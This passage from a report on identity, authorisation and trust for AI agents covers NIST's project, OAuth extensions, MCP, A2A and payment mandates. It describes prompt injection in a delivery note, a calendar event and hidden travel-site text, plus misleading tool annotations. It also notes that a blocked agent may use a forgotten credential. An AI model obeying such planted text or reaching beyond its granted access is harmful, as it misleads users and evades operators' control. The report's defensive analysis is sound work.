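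### Agents that choose their own tools

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* observed that the AI Act did not refer to agents. The Act now mentions them in one place, a list of codes added by the Digital Omnibus. Outside assessors use these codes to specify which kinds of AI they are competent to examine. "Agentic AI" appears under the last code, as an example of emerging technologies that the other codes do not cover.

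General rules may suit agents better than this suggests. ETSI's limit on permissions works whichever tool an agent picks. If the refund agent's credentials only allow refunds up to the price paid, a bad choice of tool can't make the payment system send more. ETSI also requires operators to log what the system does. The draft of prEN 18282 covers indirect prompt injection and lists lifecycle events that trigger new tests. Rules about permissions, logs and testing should also last longer than rules about any particular design. A standard written around the agents of October 2024, when work on prEN 18282 began, would already look dated.

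All these instruments rely on somebody being able to describe the system before it runs. ETSI requires an inventory of assets and their connections, and a risk assessment for each external component. But a recruiter's agent might search the internet for a background-check service, find one nobody at the company has heard of, and send it an applicant's details a few seconds later. No one would have assessed the service, and it wouldn't have been in the inventory when the company tested the agent.

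The AI Act makes this harder still. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any outside company whose tools or services the system uses or integrates. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Publicly available free and open-source tools are mostly exempt. Since the Digital Omnibus, breaches of this duty can lead to fines. Lawyers may dispute whether a system "uses" a service that an agent contacts once, but a cautious provider has to assume that it does, and an agent cannot sign such an agreement mid-task.

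The examples in the draft also centre on the model. CEN and CENELEC illustrate confidentiality attacks with the theft of training data, model parameters and system prompts. EchoLeak instead targeted emails and documents that the assistant was allowed to read. The definition is broad enough to include that attack, but a tester working only from the examples could overlook it.

The objection is stronger for some agents than for others. If a provider assesses and approves a fixed list of tools in advance and blocks the rest, the existing standards fit fairly well. The refund agent needs only the customer records, the help pages, the hosted model and the payment system, so a fixed list would barely restrict it. A personal assistant meant to deal with any shop on the internet could not do its job with a fixed list. The list also would not help the shops, which do not control which assistants contact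 them and would still need a way to find out whom each one represents.

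## Agent identity: NIST's project and the internet drafts

When a stranger's AI assistant contacts a shop, the shop first has to find out which program is calling and whom it represents. In February 2026 NIST proposed a project on agent identity at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems out of commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, want to apply identity standards that companies already use. The first round will cover only agents inside an enterprise, which can see and control both the agents and the systems they reach. Agents that arrive "from untrusted sources", as the stranger's assistant does, may follow in a future round.

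Starting inside the company is reasonable, because many companies haven't got the internal case right either. But this means the project will first test the standards where they are strongest.

### Old habits with new software

Identity systems do three jobs. Identification gives each person or program a name, authentication checks that whoever uses the name is entitled to it, and authorisation decides what they may do. In its August 2026 blog post, *Back to the Future*, NIST describes how companies rushing to deploy agents take shortcuts with all three.

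Some people give the agent their own password. If an employee of the furniture shop does this and the agent issues a refund, the log will show that the employee issued it, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. Developers create a similar problem when they run an agent on their own computer under their own account, which also lets the agent do anything they can do. Others give the agent a key that works for months, although the agent may run for only a few minutes.

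These keys often permit far too much. Replacing them with modern tokens does not solve this by itself, because an administrator can still give a token broad permissions. Excessive permissions are riskier with agents, because an agent that is blocked may try another route, and NIST warns that it may pick up a forgotten credential while doing so.

Companies that notice the risk often ask a person to approve each step. After enough requests, people click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this with an attack on logins in which the attacker sends prompts until the victim accepts one. It prefers that people approve a plan in advance, and that each agent have its own identity, tied to its operator, with narrow, short-lived permissions.

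NIST admits that none of this advice is new. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask harder questions, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action. They also ask what should happen when an agent combines information. For example, a shop assistant might be allowed to see hourly sales and the staff rota, but not what the two together reveal about how much each colleague sells.

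### Six hundred replies

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), links to a summary of the comments on a new resource hub and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. The August post also drew much of its material from the comments. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), followed on 27 October and discussed the principles for durable designs that the August post had promised.

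On 15 September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). They apply to tokens in general, but a company could use them for its agents now.

The demonstration project was still only planned in November. The government could benefit from such a project. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

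### What the existing standards do

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a running program a workload identity, so it needs no stored password. When the shop's refund agent starts, it requests an identity from a service on the same machine. The service checks facts the operating system or cloud platform can confirm, such as which account started the program and which software image it came from. If these match a record made by an administrator, the agent receives a signed credential containing its name. Other programs check the signature against the company's public key. The credential expires and the service replaces it, so a stolen copy stops working within minutes, according to SecureW2's *Agent Identity*, a vendor's glossary entry.

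The credential shows that the caller is the refund agent, but not which customer the agent is serving or what it may do for them. OAuth 2.0 handles that. Anyone who has let a calendar app read their email without giving it their email password has probably used OAuth. The app sends the user to the email provider, the user logs in there and approves the request, and the provider's authorisation server gives the app an access token. The token lists the app's permissions as short labels called scopes, such as "read mail". A scope like "make payments" is too broad for an agent with a budget, so an extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more specific permissions, such as one payment of up to 500 euros.

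An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which a thief can use as easily as its owner. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties the token to its holder:

1. The agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. With every request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short message that includes the time and the address it is calling.
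4. The API rejects the request unless the signature matches the fingerprint.

Okta recommended this kind of binding after the Drift thefts, but thieves already inside Drift's environment might have found the keys too. DPoP also does not prevent prompt injection, because a deceived agent still holds the right key.

If an agent needs help from another program, it could pass on its own token, but the helper would then have all of the agent's authority. Token exchange, an OAuth extension from 2020, lets the agent swap the token for a different one. The agent sends an authorisation server the user's token and a credential for the program that will act next, and requests a token that a particular service will accept. The server can give the new token less authority, but the standard doesn't require this. The new token can identify the user, the program now acting for them, and the programs that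 acted earlier. The service that receives it must base its decision on the user and the current program, and treat the earlier programs as information only.

Transaction tokens are a newer specification for requests that pass through many programs in one system. Each request gets a short-lived signed record of who started it and for what purpose. The programs that handle the request can read this record but cannot change it without being detected. NIST sees the tokens as a way to ensure that authority shrinks as agents delegate it. Their designers intended them for a single trusted domain, which usually means one company.

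### A flight for 500 euros

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a return flight to Lisbon by Friday, for no more than 500 euros in total. The assistant's company stores the traveller's card details and runs an authorisation server. The traveller logs in and approves the request, and the server gives the assistant a token that states the limit, the purpose and the deadline. DPoP ties the token to the assistant's key.

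The assistant hires a second company's booking agent for 20 euros. The two companies have a contract and have exchanged public keys, so the assistant's company can check the booking agent's workload identity. Its server exchanges the assistant's token for one that names the traveller and the booking agent and lowers the limit to 480 euros. Inside the booking company, a transaction token carries that limit from the program that searches for fares to the program that buys them.

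The booking agent finds a fare of 430 euros and calls the airline, which has never dealt with the assistant's company.

| Step | Who is identified | Authority left | What the airline can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller instructs the assistant | Traveller and assistant, to the assistant's company | €500 | Nothing, as it is not yet involved |
| Assistant hires the booking agent | Booking agent, to the assistant's company | €480 | Nothing, as it is not yet involved |
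| Booking agent calls the airline | Booking agent, if the airline has its company's public key | €480 | Who is calling, but not that the traveller agreed |
| Airline sells the ticket for €430 | Passenger, by the name on the booking | €50, if somebody keeps count | That the payment went through |

The chain works until the third step. If the airline already sells tickets through the booking company, it can sensibly accept the call, but it is then relying on that company, not on the traveller's permission. To check the permission, it would need the public key of the assistant's company and some reason to believe that company is careful. A valid signature would show only that the assistant's company says the traveller consented, and a dishonest company could sign the same statement without asking the traveller.

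Commenting on NIST's August post, a reader from the company Hushmesh pointed out that such dependencies accumulate. If the airline accepted the booking, it would rely on the administrators, servers and key storage of two other companies, one of which it has never heard of.

The permission can also lose its meaning as it is passed along. Rich Authorization Requests let each API define its own types of permission, so the airline's software may not recognise "one return flight". Suppose the traveller also needs to check a suitcase for 60 euros. That brings the total to 490 euros, which is over the booking agent's limit. The booking fee brings it to 510, which is over the traveller's limit of 500, but the traveller may never have thought of luggage as part of that limit.

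Somebody also has to track total spending, because the limit in a token does not fall when an agent spends money. If the booking agent buys a 430-euro ticket from each of two airlines at the same moment, each airline sees a request below the 480-euro limit, and together they charge 860 euros. Only a party that sees both purchases can stop the second. Here that is the assistant's company, because it controls the card. Payment companies have begun to develop signed mandates for this purpose.

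Business travel would be easier if the employer managed the login for both services. An emerging standard that NIST mentions, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, can then let one service obtain a token for the other by relying on the employer's login system. A private traveller usually has no login system that both services trust. FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to bind an agent's credential to its user, but NIST describes that work as early.

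### Cancelling the trip

At noon the traveller falls ill and cancels. The assistant's company can stop issuing tokens immediately, but the booking agent already holds one. Services often check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so the airline might still accept the agent's token.

The cancellation therefore has to take the same path as the authority, from the assistant's company to the booking company to the airline, and each has to act on it. The airline could instead check the token with the assistant's company before every sale, but that would be slower and would require a connection between two companies that have never dealt with each other.

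Many designers prefer to let tokens expire quickly. TechStackups, a site for developers, says this replaces revocation with expiry, which is far easier to get right at scale. That is probably true inside one company, but the delays can add up along a chain of companies. Suppose every token lasts ten minutes, and each company exchanges old tokens for fresh ones without checking whether the traveller has cancelled. The assistant's token could work for ten minutes after the cancellation. Just before it expired, somebody could exchange it for a second token, and then exchange that one for a third just before it expired too. The third token would still work almost 30 minutes after the traveller cancelled. A rule that no token may outlive the one it was exchanged for brings this back to ten minutes, but every server in the chain has to enforce it.

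Short token lifetimes are also awkward for long jobs. If the assistant has to watch fares for two weeks, it needs a longer-lasting permission to obtain new tokens, and a thief would target that permission instead. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists durable authority for work that continues while the user is away as a use case for agent authorisation.

Revoking a token doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. The airline may have issued the ticket, and the booking company may have stored the traveller's passport number. In a comment on NIST's post, a reader from the software company Atsign argued that revocation has to apply to data already delivered, and said that Atsign's system does this. That may work for data that stays inside the system, but no system can recall a number that somebody has copied elsewhere.

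### Whether identity is the right place to start

NIST's plan to build on established standards has broad support. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers the replies to a separate NIST request about agent security. Commenters widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting, though they disagreed about how much.

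David Forbes, of Block Vector Technologies, answered the August post with a paper titled *Identity Is Not Authority*. Forbes argues that after a system has identified an agent and given it access, the system must still establish the agent's authority for each consequential act, and should not carry out the act if it can't. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly objects that the web's new identity layer for agents will identify a visiting agent without settling whether to let it in.

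Forbes and Reyzelman are right about the distinction, but the standards already reflect it. OAuth exists because knowing who someone is doesn't settle what they may do, and a token for one return flight under 500 euros is fairly specific. But the token leaves out the traveller's judgement. A 19-hour journey that leaves at 4 a.m. might cost 210 euros and stay within the token's limits. Hidden text on a travel site could steer the booking agent to a 470-euro fare on which the attacker earns a commission, and every signature would still be valid. NIST is aware of the gap, since Booth and colleagues asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, but a deceived agent would probably report its intent wrongly too.

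Another objection is that permission granted at the start does not cover what the agent does later. One reader of the August post noted that an agent can switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different path to the same goal. Each permission may be valid even as the work departs from what the user agreed to. Persona (2026), an identity verification company, adds that the person who authorised the agent may be unable to see what it does next. Pindrop, which sells fraud detection, proposes to evaluate behaviour and context continuously instead of relying on fixed credentials.

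Banks already do something like this with card payments, and it might suit the assistant's company, which sees everything the assistant does. It would help the airline much less, because the airline sees a single call for a traveller it may know nothing about and so has little behaviour to evaluate. Asking the traveller to confirm every change of course would bring back approval fatigue.

A third group wants credentials that work without a shared provider. One kind is the verifiable credential, a signed statement that its holder can show to anyone, much as a traveller shows a passport. SpruceID, which builds software for these credentials, told NIST in its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that it has designed identity systems that can be adapted for agents. A commenter writing as astral100 (2026) asked NIST to add decentralised identifiers, which people can create and control without depending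 on one provider, to complement the enterprise standards, not replace them.

This proposal would fix a weakness in the chain. The traveller could sign the 500-euro permission with a key on their phone, and the airline could check that signature directly instead of relying on the assistant's company. But the airline would still not know whose key it was. A fraudster can create a thousand identifiers in minutes, so somebody the airline trusts, perhaps a bank or a government, would have to link the key to a person.

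The two camps also overlap. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists a format for verifiable credentials among the drafts of the working group responsible for OAuth. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, does not think technical controls are enough. Its *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* calls for a "trust fabric" beneath them, which would verify credentials automatically, limit what agents may do and trace their actions to accountable parties. For an airline that has sold a ticket to the wrong person, the tracing matters most.

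### CoSAI and Sharif

Two documents from 2026 try to organise the subject. One is an April paper on agent identity and access control from CoSAI, the industry coalition that received Google's risk map (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026). Like NIST, it treats agents as identities in their own right. The paper starts with examples of failure, then classifies agents by capability and risk before covering authentication and authorisation. Under this approach, an agent that looks up flight times could face weaker checks than one that spends 500 euros.

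The other, *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), is an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An individual draft is a proposal without the IETF's endorsement. It expires within six months and carries a notice that people should cite it only as "work in progress". This one expires on 27 February 2027.

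Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, separates five questions that a service should ask about an agent's action:

- Identity: who is acting?
- Authorisation: is the actor permitted to do this?
- Attestation: who vouches for these claims?
- Evidence: what can others verify independently?
- Trust: should anyone rely on the actor in future?

Agents would carry a signed "passport" with a trust level from L0 (unsigned) to L4 (fully audited). This scale measures how well an issuer can vouch for an agent's identity, whereas CoSAI's classification covers what the agent could do. The airline would want to know both, since an agent with a high trust level may still have far more power than its job requires.

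Sharif's main criticism of OAuth is that it "authenticates the container" and not what runs inside it. OAuth identifies the registered application, so if the booking company runs two copies of its agent and an attacker hijacks one, the airline can't tell them apart, and revoking the application's access stops both. The company can reduce this problem by giving each copy its own token and key, but Sharif is right that identifying the registered application does not identify a particular running agent.

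The separation of attestation from evidence is the most useful part of the draft. If the booking agent reports that it paid 430 euros, the report is only as reliable as the agent. A signed record of the exact request and reply, linked cryptographically to the record before it, is stronger evidence because nobody can change it later without detection. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), another individual draft, explains that ordinary logs often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what, what the user intended or how the permissions changed. A tamper-evident log of the purchase would help the traveller dispute it, but the log would also need to contain the original instruction.

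Sharif claims that the five layers are enough to solve the agent trust problem. That is doubtful, because none of the five questions covers who pays if the agent buys the wrong ticket. Temoshok and Abruzzi put liability in the legal structure of a trust framework, and a signature can't substitute for it. Sharif also leaves open who should issue the passports. The airline could check a passport offline with the issuer's public key, but it would first have to decide which issuers to accept. An offline check alone also can't show that the issuer withdrew the passport an hour ago.

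### What the IETF has adopted

A draft gains some standing when an IETF working group adopts it. The group has then agreed to work on the text and controls further changes, though it can still rewrite or abandon the draft.

One draft on agents has reached this stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) was written by people from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Okta, Zscaler and two other identity and security companies. It treats an agent as a workload, gives it a workload identity and uses OAuth for its permissions, without defining any new protocol. The IETF status page lists the draft as adopted, and a new version from the Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group has replaced it. The group works on how programs identify themselves when a request crosses several systems.

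The adoption gives NIST's approach modest support, because a second standards body has chosen to extend existing standards. Kasselman and colleagues proposed "a model" for agents in March, and by June they were proposing "best practices". They marked the July text as informational, so unless the working group changes that, the finished document will be guidance, not an internet standard. Several of the authors work for companies that sell identity products based on the standards it recommends, so they have both the expertise to write it and a reason to prefer those standards.

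Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the airline's problem. It combines several OAuth extensions to cover identity across different companies' domains, evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several hops. Aaron Parecki of Okta co-wrote both this draft and the adopted one. But this draft has less standing, since it was still an individual proposal in July, when a working group was about to take over the WIMSE draft.

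## MCP and A2A: shared protocols without shared trust

Companies settled on common ways for agents to exchange messages while standards bodies were still working out how an agent should prove its identity. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created, connects one agent to another. In July 2026, the project that maintains MCP reported almost half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts both protocols, counts more than 150 organisations behind A2A (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Even if the furniture shop adopted both protocols, it still wouldn't know whether to believe the stranger's assistant.

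### An MCP exchange, step by step

Suppose the shop's refund agent needs to check whether the courier recorded any damage to the lamp. The courier offers its delivery records through an MCP server, a program that presents tools in MCP's standard format. The shop's agent contains an MCP client, which sends requests to that server. The rules described here come from the 28 July 2026 version of MCP, which is still the latest, since Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next one for 30 March 2027.

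The agent first has to find the server. MCP has no finished standard for this, so an employee enters the address of the courier's server or picks the server from a directory. According to MCP's August roadmap, a working group is still designing a standard server description that software could read before connecting. Once the client has the address, it can ask which features the server supports, but it doesn't have to. It then fetches the list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the inputs it accepts.

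Next comes authorisation, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes optional. The courier could let anyone on the internet call its tools and still conform. If it does restrict access, the specification recommends a procedure based on OAuth, and most steps in that procedure are mandatory:

1. The client sends a request without a token, and the courier's server refuses it.
2. The client looks up which authorisation server issues tokens for the courier. The courier must publish this information.
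3. The client opens a browser, and a shop employee logs in and approves the access.
4. The client receives a token for the courier's server alone. The server must reject tokens issued for anyone else, and must not pass the shop's token on to another service.

The specification recommends that clients ask only for the permissions they need. It leaves how the authorisation server works to whoever runs it, so the courier decides which customers may log in and what they may see. The July version also tightened a check on the authorisation server's identity. If the server includes its name in the reply, the client must compare it with the name it expected, but for now the specification only recommends that servers include it.

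The client can then call the tool. It must send the token with every request and put the tool's name in a header, where the courier's gateway can check it without reading the rest of the request. The client also gives its own name, but this is self-reported. The server returns the delivery report, and the shop's software decides how to check it before the model reads it.

This procedure suits an employee at a desk better than an agent that works overnight. The August roadmap acknowledges that MCP authorisation assumes a person with a browser, while more and more callers are agents acting for someone who isn't there. Existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens", according to Model Context Protocol. The project plans to finish its rules for binding tokens to their holders and to define a standard way for agents to delegate authority. Until then, the shop's token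 is an ordinary bearer token, like the ones thieves took from Drift.

### When a server asks for a password

A tool sometimes needs something from the user before it can finish, and MCP calls a request for it "elicitation". In "form mode", the client shows the user a form and passes the answers to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) formally warns that servers must not use forms to ask for passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, though forms may ask for names and email addresses. To request those secrets, servers must use "URL mode", which sends the user to a web page outside the client so that the secret never reaches the model or the client's logs.

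The client must also show which server is making the request and let the user decline. Before it opens a web page, it must display the page's domain and get the user's consent.

The client's duties protect the user even from a dishonest server, provided the client's maker has implemented them. The ban on asking for secrets in a form is weaker, because a dishonest server can ignore it, or obey it and send the user to a convincing fake login page. Displaying the domain helps only people who know the courier's real domain.

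### An A2A exchange, step by step

Now suppose the customer's assistant uses A2A to send its claim to the shop's refund agent. The assistant is the client, and the shop's agent is the server. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* assumes that neither agent can see the other's memory, plans or tools.

An A2A exchange starts with an agent card, a public file in which the agent's operator describes it and explains how to reach it. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, gives the card's standard location on the operator's website and lists its fields. AI Era's *A2A Protocol* summarises the security rules in version 1.0, the version MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still listed in November.

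| Step | Required | Recommended or allowed | Left to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A card with the agent's name, skills and address | The shop may sign the card; clients should verify a signature | Whether to sign |
| Authentication | HTTPS in production; a check of every request, as the card declares | Clients should check the server's certificate | Which credentials to accept, and from whom |
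| Authorisation | Callers can see only the tasks they have permission to see | Separate permissions for each skill | What each caller may do |
| Call | An immediate reply | The reply may be an answer or a task that the client can follow | How the agent does the work |
| Result | A status for each task, such as completed or rejected | The client may ask to cancel, but this can fail | Whether the refund is justified |

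The card describes the shop to the assistant, but the shop gets no matching card about the assistant. Instead, it gets a credential of a type it accepts. If the shop requires an API key, it must already have given one to the assistant's maker. If it accepts tokens from other companies, it must already have decided which companies to trust. If it lets any caller open an account, it learns only that a returning caller is the same one as before. A2A requires the shop to check credentials but has no rule for which credentials to trust from an unknown caller.

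### What a signature on a card proves

The assistant also needs protection, because it reads the card before it has any reason to trust the shop. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that someone who substitutes a false card can redirect the assistant's requests to another machine or remove the requirement to log in.

To sign a card, the shop puts it into a standard form with a fixed order and spacing, so everyone computes the same signature from the same content. It then signs the result with a private key. The signature identifies the matching public key and may include an address where the assistant can fetch it, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes. If anyone has altered the card since it was signed, the signature check fails.

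As with Sharif's agent passports, a valid signature is only as trustworthy as the signer. A fraudster can sign a card for a fake shop with their own key, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that A2A leaves it to the operator to decide which signers to accept and what to do when a key is withdrawn. Signing is also optional, so a fraudster without a key could remove the signature from a real card and change the address. An assistant that accepts unsigned cards would not detect the change.

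Registries could list acceptable agents and servers, but there are many registries and none is complete. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched eleven sources for MCP servers, including the directories Smithery, glama.ai and pulsemcp.com, and found that no single source was adequate. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurements in July 2026, 41.6% had disappeared about three days later, so a registry that reviewed each server by hand would have trouble keeping up. For A2A, the Linux Foundation still lists consolidating registry efforts as future work.

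Even with a complete registry, the shop would know only that a server exists, unless the registry's operator checked each entry and removed servers that misbehaved. If the operator did both, the registry could become the public list of approved members that a trust framework needs.

### An authenticated server can still mislead

Even if the courier is honest and the shop connects to its real server over an encrypted connection with a valid token, the report the shop gets back could still do harm. Delivery reports often contain notes, and a dishonest customer could ask the driver to record a "message for the seller" with instructions for the refund agent. Authentication shows that the courier sent the report, but not who wrote each line of it. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack with a malicious description in a Google Calendar event. The MCP server worked correctly, returning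 the event as written, but it passed the text to an agent that also had a tool for running code.

A dishonest server can also misdescribe its own tools. MCP lets a server attach annotations to a tool, such as `readOnlyHint`, which marks the tool as changing nothing. A server could put that annotation on a tool that deletes files, and a client that relies on it may skip its usual confirmation.

Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts the argument over this feature in a March post. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, telling clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers, and letting each client decide which servers to trust. A client should assume that a tool without annotations may be destructive. But according to the post, most clients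 treat installing a server as the decision to trust it. An employee who installed the courier's server to look up one parcel would have made that decision without thinking about it.

Judging each tool separately would not be enough either. The post applies Willison's "lethal trifecta" to MCP, whose users routinely combine tools from several servers. The shop might connect one server that reads customer records, another that reads complaints and a third that sends email. Even if none were malicious and all were accurately described, together they would let an attacker steal the records. No single server's operator could see this risk. The maintainers recommend enforcing firm guarantees through network controls or by running the tool in an isolated environment, for the same reason that the shop's refund cap is in the payment system.

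### Weaknesses in deployed servers

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well operators protect MCP servers on the public internet. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each one an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that answered properly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

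Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Another 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. The open access is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers the researchers examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records of names, phone numbers and addresses.

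The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. This result needs more caution because the 119 are a non-random sample of about 5% of the OAuth servers. To make testing practical, the researchers chose servers that let unknown client software register itself automatically, and they had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. The sample therefore probably leans towards weaker servers. The most common type of flaw, found in 96.6% of the sample, involved automatic registration, the same feature the researchers used to choose the servers.

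Automatic registration exists because a server's operator can't know every client in advance. But an attacker can use it to register a client that sends login codes to the attacker's website, then trick a user into approving that client. The July version of MCP advises developers to stop using automatic registration. Its preferred replacement identifies a client by a web address where the client's maker publishes its details. This ties the client to a domain, but an attacker can also own a domain.

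Padilla tested 414 servers two months later and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, which includes servers with fixed keys because they also lack OAuth. The two samples came from different sources, so the gap does not show that security got worse. Padilla also tested the tools themselves and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. One was SQL injection, which is far older than MCP. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise found that most of 24 confirmed cases were long-familiar flaws, such as letting an attacker run commands on the server.

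These studies mostly concern honest operators who made mistakes. Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume that the server is trustworthy. Nobody has a good count of dishonest operators, but *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers found malicious servers easy to build and hard to detect.

### Neutral governance

The companies that invented these protocols no longer own them alone. In June 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took over A2A from Google. In December Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic contributed MCP to it. A2A moved into the new foundation on 17 August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported.

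InfoQ (2025) lists Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google, Bloomberg and Cloudflare among the Agentic AI Foundation's top-tier members. Membership grew from fewer than 40 to more than 250 in about eight months, according to AlgeriaTech. JPMorgan Chase, American Express and Huawei joined in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) also lists Stripe and some government organisations. The foundation may find it easier than NIST to write rules that companies in rival countries accept, because its members include a Chinese company as well as American ones.

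Neutral governance makes it harder for one company to shape a protocol to favour its own products. According to Particle.news' *Industry Heavyweights Launch Agentic AI Foundation Under the Linux Foundation*, technical committees rather than funders set the roadmaps. The founders still have plenty of influence, since people from Anthropic and Amazon are managing MCP's next release.

The foundation's projects control what goes into each specification. MCP's maintainers also grade the official developer kits by how well they follow the specification, and Model Context Protocol records that the Ruby kit reached the top grade after passing every conformance test. A developer can still use a top-graded kit to build a server with no login. The foundation has no practical way to make the courier fix such a server, particularly if the courier isn't a member. Membership doesn't certify security, and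 the foundation offers no contract that decides who pays when a server gives false information.

### The case for keeping protocols small

MCP's maintainers have a serious argument for leaving trust out of the protocol. They write in the March post that if a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, its author is asking for a "contract". Such a guarantee belongs in the authorisation system or the environment where the tool runs. Adding an "honest" field to the protocol would not ensure that anyone filled it in truthfully. Users' needs also differ widely. Rules strict enough for a bank would be excessive for a hobbyist sharing a recipe search, and might have kept the hobbyist from using MCP. A small protocol that everyone uses gives the bank a common base for its own rules.

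The project has followed this policy. In *The Official MCP 2026 Roadmap Names the Enterprise Gaps*, Dumbris (2026) observes that the maintainers named four things large companies lacked, including audit trails and single sign-on, and assigned them to optional extensions and a working group.

The policy has produced results inside companies. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that was stable by mid-2026, lets an employer decide centrally which MCP servers its staff can use, and staff get access when they first log in. But the employer already had authority over its staff and ran the login system, so the extension only had to carry out decisions the employer was entitled to make.

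Nobody has that authority between strangers. The shop can't count on an audit trail from the courier if the courier is free to leave the extension out. The defenders' best precedent is the web, whose basic protocol also didn't settle which sites to trust. Browser makers later settled much of that by choosing which certificate issuers to accept and warning users away from unencrypted sites. They could do this because nearly every visitor came through a handful of browsers. The makers of the most popular assistants may eventually have similar power over tool servers, but that wouldn't help the shop decide which assistants to believe.

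The argument is weaker for basic access control. MCP's first version had no login requirements for remote servers, but the maintainers have since moved several protections into the core, such as the rule that a server must reject tokens meant for another service. Such a rule would be hard to add later as an option because clients and servers have to follow it in the same way. Requiring a login for every server would go too far, since a public weather service doesn't need one. The maintainers could instead require operators who leave a server open to declare that they did so on purpose, which might have alerted the company that exposed its customer database.

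The maintainers are probably right that rules about honesty and losses belong above the protocol, but someone needs a reason to write those rules and a way to punish violators. Card networks have both, and payment companies have begun building extensions for purchases by agents.

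## Agent payments: trust rules backed by card networks

Card networks already have the kind of trust framework that MCP's maintainers left for others to build. Visa and Mastercard admit the banks that issue cards and the banks that serve shops, hold both to a rulebook, and can fine or expel a member that breaks it. When a shopper disputes a payment, the rulebook determines whether the shopper's bank can take the money back from the shop's bank (a chargeback). Temoshok and Abruzzi used debit cards to explain what a trust framework is, so payments are a likely place for a trust framework for agents to appear first.

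But the rules assume that a person chose the goods and placed the order. If an agent placed it, the shop can't tell whether the cardholder wanted the goods, and the bank can't easily tell a mistaken order from one made with a stolen card. Google, Visa and Mastercard have each published a design meant to supply the missing evidence.

### Google's signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an extension to protocols such as A2A. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, and a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it. Each is "open" while it contains only the shopper's conditions and "closed" once it refers to a specific order. A shopper who is present signs the closed mandates. To have the agent buy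 something later, the shopper signs the open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones when it finds a suitable offer.

A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, stands between the shopper and the shop. It has access to the card and releases a payment token for the purchase. A "trusted surface", a screen that must not depend on a language model, shows the shopper the terms and collects their approval. Every check on a mandate must run in conventional code. These rules are needed because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. This is close to David C's advice to plan for the worst case.

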